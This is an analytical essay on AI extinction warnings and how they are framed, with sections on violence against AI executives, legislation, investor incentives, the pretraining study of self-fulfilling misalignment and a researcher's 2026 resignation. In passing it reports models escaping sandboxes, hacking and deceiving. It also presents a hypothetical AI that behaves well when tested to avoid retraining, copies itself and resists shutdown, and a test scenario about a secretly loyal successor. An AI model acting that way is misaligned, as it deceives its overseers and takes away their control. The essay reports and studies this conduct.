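The most useful clue about wording comes from focus groups in the summer of 2026. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how conservatives and liberals reacted to a script about AI risk as they listened. The July version argued that people should fear a catastrophe because Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had warned of one. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

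In August, Engagious used an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, instead of the three executives. An OpenAI model had escaped the closed environment where it was supposed to run, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of this, and many were horrified. Dangers that had seemed like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

This makes sense, because a real incident is evidence that listeners can assess without trusting the person who mentions it. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script, including an admission that the subject sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not account for all of the improvement. Engagious published no scores or participant numbers.

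In the first round, people supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included making companies report incidents and keep a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives liked such specific measures better than "more regulation". The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) also found in a poll that support for oversight held up when the wording changed, even though most of its policy questions paired each option with the strongest objection to it. The institute campaigns for regulation, but this is a fairly demanding way to measure support. If people already support a measure, frightening them more may not be necessary, and it may be more useful to persuade them that the measure matters enough to affect their vote.

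None of the before-and-after tests followed people beyond the session, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted. The tests also provide little evidence about behaviour. Hoes and Gilardi included a petition for responsible AI development in their experiments on extinction headlines, but their main results are about beliefs. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) examined signatures on real Change.org petitions in an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. That experiment was about AI's effect on the economy. A similar study of takeover warnings would be valuable.

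### Should campaigners start with extinction?

People who think AI could end humanity disagree about whether warnings should start with that claim. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigns to begin with jobs and children. They think the phrase "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" gets attention but triggers people's defences against thoughts of their own death. They also think most people underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They admit they are inferring this from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence for AI.

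They also discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that they think raised public concern. They answer that people then remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This explanation is not very convincing for an American audience, most of whom had never seen a bombed city.

The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends avoiding jargon and explaining your perspective before you bring up "existential risk". It suggests "human extinction" as a plainer phrase, so a speaker can follow this advice and still be blunt.

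MIRI wants people to state the full belief. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) gives the organisation's aim as persuading the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. MIRI believes nothing less will prevent the destruction of humanity, and notes that policymakers mostly work through compromise. Someone with this view has little use for a supporter who joined out of concern about jobs and will leave once Congress passes a law on retraining. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that their own approach could similarly stall at a partial measure, such as age limits for chatbots.

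In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares also thinks that listeners pick up on how a speaker feels about a claim. In his view, they will treat the belief that AI will kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats it as an obvious and serious threat.

He is probably right that embarrassment spreads, as it did in the smoke-filled room experiment. But his evidence is mostly his own experience, and confidence makes false claims more persuasive too. Confidence can also annoy listeners who don't find the danger obvious. They may feel talked down to, with some reason, since researchers who know the arguments well give very different estimates of its probability.

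The better argument for speaking plainly is honesty. Someone who expects extinction but talks only about chatbots and homework is hiding their main reason for wanting a law. If listeners find out, they may wonder what else the speaker has left out. But someone who really does worry about jobs can talk about them without hiding anything. MIRI also hopes that candour will make it easier for others to raise the subject. This seems to have happened since 2023, though ChatGPT surely helped.

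Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, because companies can't precisely choose a system's goals when they train it. They ask for an international treaty to stop anyone from building one. The title is frightening, but its "if" also implies a remedy, which is not to build it. But only governments can sign a treaty, so readers who agree with the book can't carry out that remedy themselves.

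On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which asked readers only to sign. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Unlike the 2023 extinction statement, it proposed a remedy. Its preamble listed several dangers, starting with people becoming economically obsolete and ending with extinction. Signing takes a minute and did not bring about a prohibition, so the signatures are weak evidence that this wording would get people to do anything harder.

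Campaigners have also changed whom they talk to. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to get elite institutions to take the danger seriously, and that safety groups are now turning to social videos. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a campaign group, together got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one video it paid a creator to make got 1.6 million, though views show only that people heard the warning.

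You can probably get support for a law on testing or incident reports without convincing anyone that humanity might die out. But if you want to stop superintelligence altogether, you eventually have to explain that risk, because concerns about jobs and homework wouldn't justify stopping it. The focus groups suggest it helps to begin with something that has already happened.

### One warning, written three ways

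Here is the same concern in three versions:

- The typical AI researcher sees a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently take away its power.
- The typical AI researcher sees a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently take away its power. Ask your representative to vote for independent safety tests of the most powerful models before companies release them.
- A company puts an AI system in charge of its research. The system works out that the engineers would retrain it if they knew its aims, so it behaves well whenever they test it. By the time they find copies of it on other computers, they can't switch it off.

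Nobody has tested these against one another, so any prediction is a guess based on the studies above.

The bare probability would probably have the least effect. It is the most accurate of the three about what researchers think, but many Americans already give a higher number when asked, and some would find 5% reassuring. Others would be alarmed but have no advice to act on. Health messages without advice still had a small positive effect on average, so the bare probability is more likely to change attitudes slightly and behaviour hardly at all than to backfire.

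Adding the request should make people more likely to act. Health messages with advice had about twice the effect of those without it, and they worked better when they asked for a single act, such as getting a vaccine, than when they asked for a lasting change of habits. Writing to a representative is also a single act. Safety testing is the kind of specific measure that people in the focus groups supported even if they didn't fear a catastrophe, so the request might persuade readers who aren't worried by the 5% figure. Its weakness is that readers may doubt that their letter matters or that tests can detect a dangerous model, and a more frightening first sentence could deepen that doubt.

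The scenario would probably be the most memorable and widely shared, but many readers would think of *Terminator*. In the AI Impacts poll, arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control raised estimates more than arguments about dangerous new agents. The scenario also carries the greatest risk of alarmism. Each added detail makes a story more vivid but less probable, and without a stated probability readers can't tell whether the writer thinks it has a 1% or a 90% chance of happening. Replacing the invented incident with a real one would make the scenario more believable, but it would still need the second version's request to give readers something to do.

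## 2023 to 2026: the harms blamed on alarmism

A warning can do harm even if the danger is real. Critics have blamed talk of extinction for scaring students out of the field, provoking violence, producing bad laws and enriching the companies accused of creating the danger. Some AI researchers have added that AI systems may learn to misbehave from training on text about AI misbehavior.

### Students who stay away from AI

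In June 2023, Andrew Ng promised to keep an open mind and talk to people who feared that AI could cause human extinction. By October he had done so and was unconvinced. They had described terrorists using AI to make a bioweapon, or an AI wiping out humanity without noticing, as humans have done to other species. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, a letter in his newsletter *The Batch*, Ng complained that these arguments amounted to "it could happen". He said he could no more prove them wrong than prove that radio signals from Earth won't lead aliens to come and kill us.

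As an example of the harm, Ng described high-school students taking courses designed by Kira Learning, a company his investment firm backs. They had said they were apprehensive about AI because they had heard it might lead to human extinction, and they did not want to be part of that. Ng wondered whether such fears were keeping young people away from careers that would be good for them and for society.

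He doesn't say how many students told the company this, or whether any of them changed their plans. It is also debatable whether changing their plans would be a mistake. A student who gives up a good career because of a false rumour is worse off. But if AI could kill everyone, refusing to help build it is a reasonable act of conscience, like a chemist's refusal to work on nerve gas. Even then, refusing might backfire, because less conscientious people would do the work instead.

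Some people have made major life decisions based on their fears or expectations about AI. In August 2025 Forbes reported on a student who left MIT because she worried that AI might kill her before she could graduate, then went to work for the Center for AI Safety. The same month Nate Soares of MIRI told *The Atlantic* that he wasn't saving for retirement because he didn't expect the world to be around.

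Abandoning a degree or a pension makes sense only if the danger is very likely. If you accept the median AI researcher's estimate and think there is a 5% chance that AI will make your pension useless, the expected value of your savings falls by about a twentieth, which is no reason to stop saving. Anyone who hears "5%" and quits either one has misunderstood the warning. Someone who shares Soares's much higher estimate would be acting consistently, but will be poor in old age if that estimate is wrong.

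Undergraduate enrolment in American computing programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026 and by 18% over two years, according to the National Student Clearinghouse ("Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs", Business Standard, October 2026). The fall could mean that Ng's worry came true on a large scale, but press coverage links it to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs.

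The timing fits that explanation better. The two figures imply a drop of about 7% in the first year and 12% in the second, but warnings of extinction reached the public in 2023, when computing was still growing fast. The new wave of warnings in September 2026 came too late to influence most students who enrolled that autumn. The totals could still hide a small effect of fear. To find it, researchers would have to ask students who considered computing why they chose something else.

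### Threats and attacks

At least two men accused of threatening or attacking OpenAI seem to have feared that AI would destroy humanity.

Sam Kirchner co-founded Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent ban on AI development and describes itself as non-violent. According to the group's account, reported in City Journal, in November 2025 Kirchner assaulted a member who had refused to let him buy a weapon with the group's money, and made statements that led others to fear for employees of AI companies. Two days later he disappeared. On 21 November OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that people had called the police to say he was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people".

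Nobody was hurt. City Journal notes it was unclear whether Kirchner was the man one caller reported making threats near an office. He was still missing in April 2026, so the evidence about his motive comes from people who knew him. Futurism, summarising an article in *The Atlantic*, reports that he grew angry at the group's slow progress as he came to see AI as a looming threat to humanity's existence.

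The evidence about the other man is much more direct. Prosecutors allege that at about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026 Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to a gate. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and told security guards that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was injured.

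Police found kerosene and a document headed "Your Last Warning" on the man accused of attacking the OpenAI CEO's home with a Molotov cocktail. The document called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). The federal complaint, quoted in OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), mentions a discussion of "our impending extinction". If the allegations are true, fear of extinction was at least part of the motive.

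An FBI official called the attack "planned, targeted and extremely serious". The defence blames a mental health crisis. Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to attempted murder in May, and his public defender said he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI before the crisis (The Washington Times, 2026). At another hearing, she said he had started seeing a psychiatrist in February, and the prosecutor complained that most of a doctor's report was blacked out (Courthouse News).

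In July the defence said he had been in acute psychosis at the time. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) adds that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, or treatment instead of prosecution, though his lawyers were not seeking it then. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. He is presumed innocent unless convicted.

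The two accounts of his motive are compatible. A person in psychosis can plan, and delusions often draw on the fears of the surrounding culture. Without warnings about AI, he might have fixed on some other enemy or stayed at home in Texas. A trial could establish what he believed and whether he was ill, but probably not what he would have done if he had never heard that AI might cause human extinction.

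### Which threats have to do with extinction?

Many other threats against AI companies have different or unclear motives. Two days after the attack on Altman's home, police arrested two people over possible gunfire nearby. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News that the incident had nothing to do with Altman.

*The Wall Street Journal* described more cases in July. On 15 April a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby carrying an envelope with an executive's name on it, said that the executive was "going to be killed" and claimed he needed to warn someone. That month another man, who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name, allegedly threatened to skin employees' children as punishment for a theft he accused the company of. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) attributes the surge in threats to mounting opposition to AI in general.

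Opposition to data centres has also turned violent. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) mentions shots fired at the home of an Indianapolis councillor, where someone left a note reading "No data centers". Police gave no motive. In September protesters ransacked an AI lab and left graffiti urging people to burn data centres. Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, links the attack to anxiety about an AI doomsday, but someone angry about jobs or electricity bills could equally have written the graffiti.

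South Korean police raided a man's home after he threatened, in a conversation with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, to blow up the company's headquarters. Digital Journal's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reports that he was apparently joking, out of frustration with Claude's answers.

So not every threat against an AI company can be attributed to extinction warnings. But Kirchner and Moreno-Gama had both associated with people who campaign against AI because they fear for humanity, so the link shouldn't be dismissed.

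### Do the warnings radicalise people?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes a newsletter called AI Panic, thinks the people giving the warnings share the blame. She told Goldman that when prominent figures such as Eliezer Yudkowsky insist that extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised if someone takes extreme action. In her view, apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious followers looking for a purpose, even if nobody calls for violence. Critics had made the same argument after Kirchner disappeared, for example in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*.

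Warnings about AI takeover could plausibly lead to violence, because someone who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone, including their own family, may see attacking them as self-defence. Some of the warnings have also mentioned force. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce a worldwide ban. He opposes violence by individuals, but a desperate reader may overlook the difference between that and states enforcing an agreement.

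Believing that AI will cause human extinction doesn't justify an attack like the one on Altman's home. Several companies in several countries are building advanced AI, and they would continue if one chief executive died. Violence would also discredit the campaign for regulation, the remedy most of these groups want.

Violence blamed on these warnings is very rare. In the Politico poll of September 2026, 17% of Americans, or about 45 million adults, were almost certain that AI could destroy humanity. The two clearest cases of the past year involve one man who disappeared and another who may have been psychotic. But a rare attack can still kill people, and a warning that reaches tens of millions will reach some who are unstable.

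The groups that warn about AI condemned the attack on Altman's home. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, called it a "despicable and utterly indefensible act" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). The suspect had posted 34 messages over two years on the public Discord server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the most advanced AI. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) reports that none contained an explicit call to violence and that moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. He had no role in the group. In December 2025 he had written on the server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." He also joined Stop AI's forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI wrote, in a statement that Goldman quotes, that he stopped posting there after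 being told it would.

PauseAI argues that peaceful movements make violence less likely, because frightened people look for something to do and without a movement they would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. This is consistent with the research on fear appeals, but no study has compared places with and without such groups, and PauseAI has an obvious interest in the conclusion. Kirchner is a difficult case for the argument, since he helped found a peaceful movement and grew impatient with it, but his colleagues noticed, refused him the money and told the police.

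Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing groups that want regulation with those that want to destroy technology by force. He also thinks ignoring people's concerns makes violence more likely. His example is the Luddites, who objected to machines that were disrupting their lives and turned to violence after nobody listened.

A rival explanation is that people who promote AI are more to blame. Experts quoted in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) think that describing AI as both inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. The two explanations overlap, because some executives who call AI inevitable also warn that it may be catastrophic. That combination may be the worst, because people hear that they are in danger and that no lawful protest will help. After the attack, Altman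 wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked everyone to tone down the rhetoric.

### Do frightened legislators write bad laws?

In his October 2023 letter, Ng also wrote that lobbyists for some large companies were trying to convince politicians that AI is so dangerous that large models should need a government licence. He thought these companies wanted to avoid competing with open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. 80 Level's *Google Brain Founder* quotes him as saying that licensing "would crush innovation". AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* had made a similar objection to the pause letter that spring, arguing that the letter benefited the companies it sought to regulate.

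Licences can favour big companies because much of the cost doesn't depend on the applicant's size. If a licence costs $5 million in lawyers and testing, it takes 0.1% of the budget of a company with $5 billion to spend and a quarter of the budget of a start-up with $20 million. Ng was describing a real proposal. In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license models above a certain level of capability.

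SB 1047, a California bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft, is a good test of the prediction because fear of extinction clearly played a part in it. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. It would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would not have needed a licence, but they would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and take reasonable care to prevent disasters, such as an attack with a biological weapon.

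The bill would have done little to protect big companies from smaller competitors. A start-up training a $20 million model would have been exempt. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic decided after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Companies sometimes misjudge their interests, but three of the largest are unlikely to have opposed a law they expected to let them dominate the market.

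The claim that the bill would have slowed useful work is harder to dismiss. Meta gave its models away, and the bill could have made it liable if someone else adapted one for an attack. Meta might then have stopped releasing its best models, which would have hurt the start-ups and universities that relied on them. Legislators tried to fix this by amending the bill so that developers did not have to be able to shut down copies outside their control, and anyone who spent more than $10 million adapting a model took over responsibility for the result. But most people who adapt a model spend far less than that, so much of the problem remained.

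Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out large and expensive models, whatever people used them for. Ng had argued along similar lines in a written statement to senators in December 2023, which compared AI to electricity and recommended regulating its applications, such as medical devices and software that decides who gets insurance, but not the technology itself. This works well for biased insurance software, where the harm comes from one particular use, but badly for the danger that worries the Center for AI Safety, because a model that copied itself out of a laboratory or helped a terrorist would do harm without anyone having approved an application. Whether the bill was a bad law therefore depends partly on how likely such events are, which the two sides already disagreed about.

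Because Newsom vetoed the bill, nobody can measure what it would have done. In 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It took effect in January 2026, and AI has advanced very quickly since. Companies may have spent some time and money complying, but the law has not visibly slowed them. So the laws that fear has produced in California are much weaker than the licences Ng expected. Opposition like his may be one of the reasons, in which case his objection was still useful.

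### Does talk of doom attract investors?

Some critics think AI companies rely on investors to reason that a product that could destroy the world must be powerful, and therefore worth a lot of money. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called the extinction statement of May 2023 "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" (PopSci's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*). Nicolelis's "marketing of fear" is a version of the same charge. Ng argued in his 2024 Halloween letter that some AI scientists and developers have direct incentives to create fear (The Batch).

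In his earlier letter, Ng had questioned the motives of a wider group. He wrote that individuals can earn speaking fees, charities can raise money to fight phantoms they conjured up, and legislators can collect campaign contributions for being tough on technology companies. He accepted that many of the people who worry are sincere. The other side's incentives are at least as large, since anyone who invests in AI, as Ng does, stands to lose from rules that slow it down.

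An incentive to use a method does not show that it works, and critics disagree about the direction of the effect. Robert Atkinson, whose think tank gave out the Luddite award, feared that talk of doom would reduce support for AI research. Such talk could both excite investors and worry the politicians who fund university research.

The rise in investment since 2023 can't settle whether warnings of extinction attract money, because ChatGPT is enough to explain it. A better test would be to show professional investors the same business plan with and without a paragraph about extinction, and ask how much they would invest. Researchers could also look at share prices. If a company's shares and its rivals' shares all rise by 3% after one of its executives warns of catastrophe, the warning probably gave the company no advantage over its rivals, though it could have lifted the whole industry.

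Investor documents are also useful evidence of what a company thought would persuade investors. In April 2023 TechCrunch published details of a pitch by Anthropic, whose leaders signed the extinction statement the following month. The company predicted that its models could automate large parts of the economy, and that whoever trained the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. The quoted passages appealed to greed and the fear of missing out, and investors did not need to believe in extinction to find them attractive. But this is only one pitch, and its readers could have heard the company's warnings elsewhere.

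There is better evidence that sincere warnings helped the industry get started. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, who became one of their first investors. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 largely because he was afraid of what Google, which had bought DeepMind, might do with superintelligence. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

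Altman may have enjoyed teasing a critic, and he had an interest in presenting his company as the natural result of worrying about AI. But Musk's reasons and the introduction to Thiel are both well documented. People who thought superintelligence was dangerous also thought it was possible and important, and some of their readers decided they had better build it first. DeepMind's founders wanted to build AGI before they met Thiel, so they might have found the money elsewhere, though later.

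This is probably the most serious harm on the list for anyone who believes the warnings. If Altman is right, people who feared a dangerous machine sped up its development. His claim gives less support to the critics who call the warnings a marketing trick, because Yudkowsky wasn't selling anything and has spent years asking these companies to stop.

### Do models learn from stories about hostile AI?

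In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. In post-training, its developers train it further to behave as a helpful assistant. The pretraining text includes decades of stories in which computers lie to people and kill them, along with many articles that explain why a real AI might do so. When the model predicts what "an AI assistant" would do next, it could draw on these stories and articles. The model's predictions become the assistant's words, so if it predicts a lie, the assistant tells one. Researchers call this effect self-fulfilling misalignment.

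Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, which is tiny by current standards. Each read roughly 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The models differed only in what they read about AI:

- "Ordinary text" used a normal collection of web pages.
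- "AI text removed" used the same collection after a filter had taken out documents about AI or about hostile non-human minds such as HAL. These made up about 9% of the pretraining data.
- "Hostile AI added" used the ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents in which AIs misbehave.
- "Well-behaved AI added" used the ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents in which AIs face similar temptations and do the right thing.

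The almost 15 million invented documents imitated news stories, research papers, lectures and film plots. Tice and colleagues then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it either follow the developers' goals or only appear to follow them while staying secretly loyal to the model's own.

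Some scenarios came from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the invented documents covered similar situations. The others came from textbooks, and none of the invented documents had been written for them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| Model | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
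| AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Hostile AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

After training on documents about hostile AI, the models chose the misaligned action six percentage points more often, but only in scenarios like those in the documents. The extra documents made no difference in the textbook scenarios. Even the model trained on millions of stories about treacherous machines did not choose the misaligned action clearly more often than the 50% expected from random choice between the two actions.

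The filtering result gives the worry more support, since removing text about AI lowered the misalignment rate by 14 points in one set of scenarios and 18 in the other. But the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as warnings about takeover and science fiction, so the result doesn't show how much the warnings contributed.

Adding examples of well-behaved AIs worked much better than removing examples of badly behaved ones. The benefit carried over to the textbook scenarios and persisted after post-training. When Tice and colleagues told the post-trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time in the article scenarios, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

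After post-training, the model pretrained on text about hostile AIs behaved better than the model pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct bad behaviour more easily if the pretraining data contained plenty of it. But when they added the documents about hostile AIs only near the end of pretraining, some of the harmful effect lasted through post-training.

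These experiments have obvious limits, which Tice and colleagues acknowledge. The models chose between two written options, which is much easier than working alone for hours, but they were too weak for a more realistic test. The researchers had the budget to train each version only once, and their post-training was simpler than what the leading companies use. Larger models may be more affected by their pretraining text, or post-training may override more of that effect.

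"Teaching Claude Why" (May 2026), by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, used more capable models, older versions of Claude. They found that stories about AIs behaving well improved a model's behaviour, as did documents about the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. They didn't test whether doom stories make a model worse. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training it directly on cases like those in the test improved its score there but not in separate audits. Both studies, using different methods, suggest that good examples can change how a model behaves in new situations.

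If one writer stopped writing about AI takeover, it would make almost no difference. The hostile documents that Tice and colleagues added were as long as around four million thousand-word essays, at about 1,300 tokens each, and they raised misalignment by at most six points in that experiment. If everyone stopped, the effect might be larger, but people would also lose the chance to discuss the danger and do something about it.

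The companies have an easier option because they choose their models' training data. Adding examples of good AI behavior during roughly the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, though average scores on tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points. Many of the helpful documents described an AI that considers deceiving people or seizing power and decides against it, so a model can be trained on text about the danger and still learn to behave well.

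## September to December 2026: a researcher's resignation and the reaction

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026, aged 27, he resigned and explained why in seven posts on X. Researchers had left AI companies over safety before, but their warnings had not spread nearly as far.

### Seven posts and a round of interviews

In the first post, Coxon wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards self-improving superintelligence. *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), by the blogger paddo, discusses several of the later posts. In the third, Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives who choose sensible-sounding words for the press admit in private that they are afraid. In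 the fourth, he wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but want to reach superintelligence first because they don't trust anyone else to act responsibly. In the fifth, he objected to a private company making such a decision, and in the sixth he wrote that preventing a global race might require a "temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He also called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

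Coxon had spent about three years at the two companies, so he was in a good position to report what his colleagues said. His charge of irresponsibility is a judgment that he did not support with evidence of misconduct. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety in his four months there, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) points out that he never called the companies' safety work fake, only inadequate given that pressure. Whether the companies are acting irresponsibly therefore depends on how dangerous the race is and whether a company would make it safer by dropping out.

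On 9 September Coxon told Anderson Cooper on CNN that what he found "most scary" was AI making itself more intelligent. But according to TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026), he thinks we don't have to worry about AI wiping out the world yet. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), he said that the development of AI "doesn't look that different from" *Terminator*. The comparison is memorable, but it gives listeners an excuse to dismiss the warning as a film plot. When he appeared on PBS on 17 September, OpenAI had just announced six new cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models, according to PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026).

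### Why this warning spread

The posts went up late on Tuesday in California, when it was already Wednesday in Europe, so some outlets, such as Harici (2026) in Turkey, date them to 9 September. Reported view counts differ mainly because the posts kept gaining views. Harding's *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits* gives 86 million views for the first post on Wednesday morning, and Axios gives over 115 million later that day. By Sunday 13 September, paddo found 169 million.

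The 169 million views on X may include the same person more than once, and they include people who scrolled past. They brought 790,000 likes, about one for every 214 views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) treats the audience as over 100 million accounts signalling that the subject had become acceptable, which is a milder version of Cantril's mistake about the *War of the Worlds* broadcast. Polls from that autumn don't clearly show whether the posts changed many minds.

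Still, the reach was unusually wide. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and complained that safety had lost out to "shiny products", his post got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post about leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about a million.

paddo thinks the difference was that Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him. Lichtenberg gives more weight to timing. By September, large majorities opposed data centres in their own area, so many people were already angry with the industry. The danger also seemed less hypothetical than before. Over the summer, as Fortune (2026) recalls, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that models of theirs had escaped from tests and got into real computer systems. All of this came together in one week, so nobody can say how much each part contributed.

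Lichtenberg also mentions the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for the process by which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. The process works equally well for true and false beliefs, so 169 million views are not evidence that Coxon was right or that the reaction was hysteria.

Some people suspected a campaign. The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the first post, and three AI policy accounts shared the post within 15 minutes. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks Coxon probably told safety groups beforehand and asked them to amplify his posts, which is normal practice. Lambert doubts that anyone involved expected the posts to spread so widely. That seems right, because companies coordinate announcements with newspapers every week and hardly any reach 100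 million views.

The Daily Wire (2026), a conservative outlet, repeated the old charge of "AI hysteria" and complained that a "random guy" had appeared on nearly every television station as an expert. Coxon was an expert on how companies train models and a witness to what their staff believe, but he had no special expertise on how a species might die out. Few interviewers seem to have made this distinction.

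### From "the next decade" to "this decade"

Within hours, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that he personally put the chance at over 10% "within the next decade". He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem.

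Others supported Coxon. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, who wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Joe Benton, a safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the time called for "extreme caution", which is much weaker than agreeing about extinction.

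Hubinger's estimate covers the ten years to September 2036, whereas Coxon had been talking about the end of the decade, about four years away. Several reports conflated the two periods. Axios began by saying that three researchers had warned AI could destroy humans "this decade", although it quoted Hubinger's actual words a few lines later. paddo's summary put the chance of extinction at over 10% "this decade", but the article below it quotes Hubinger correctly.

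Because of the slip, people who heard "over 10% this decade" heard a claim at least twice as strong as the one Hubinger made, unless his own figure is well above 10%. If the risk were equal in every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about a 4% chance by the end of 2030. Hubinger may well think the later years are more dangerous, because AI will be more capable by then, and in that case his figure for 2030 would be lower still.

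Coxon's warning also changed. He had reported what people building AI believe could happen, but a Fortune headline presented the claim that AI could kill us all by 2030 as his own. Huxiu's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), a Chinese translation of an English essay by Ian Duncan, made the warning milder by changing "the end of the decade" to the end of this century, 70 years later. Since the errors went in both directions, carelessness explains them better than a wish to frighten people.

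A warning in a short post should be worded so that it stays accurate when others shorten it further. "By 2036" would have been harder to get wrong than "within the next decade". Hubinger could hardly have foreseen that his reply would get 37 million views in two days, but people who give such estimates in future will have less excuse for not expecting a wide audience.

### How would everyone die?

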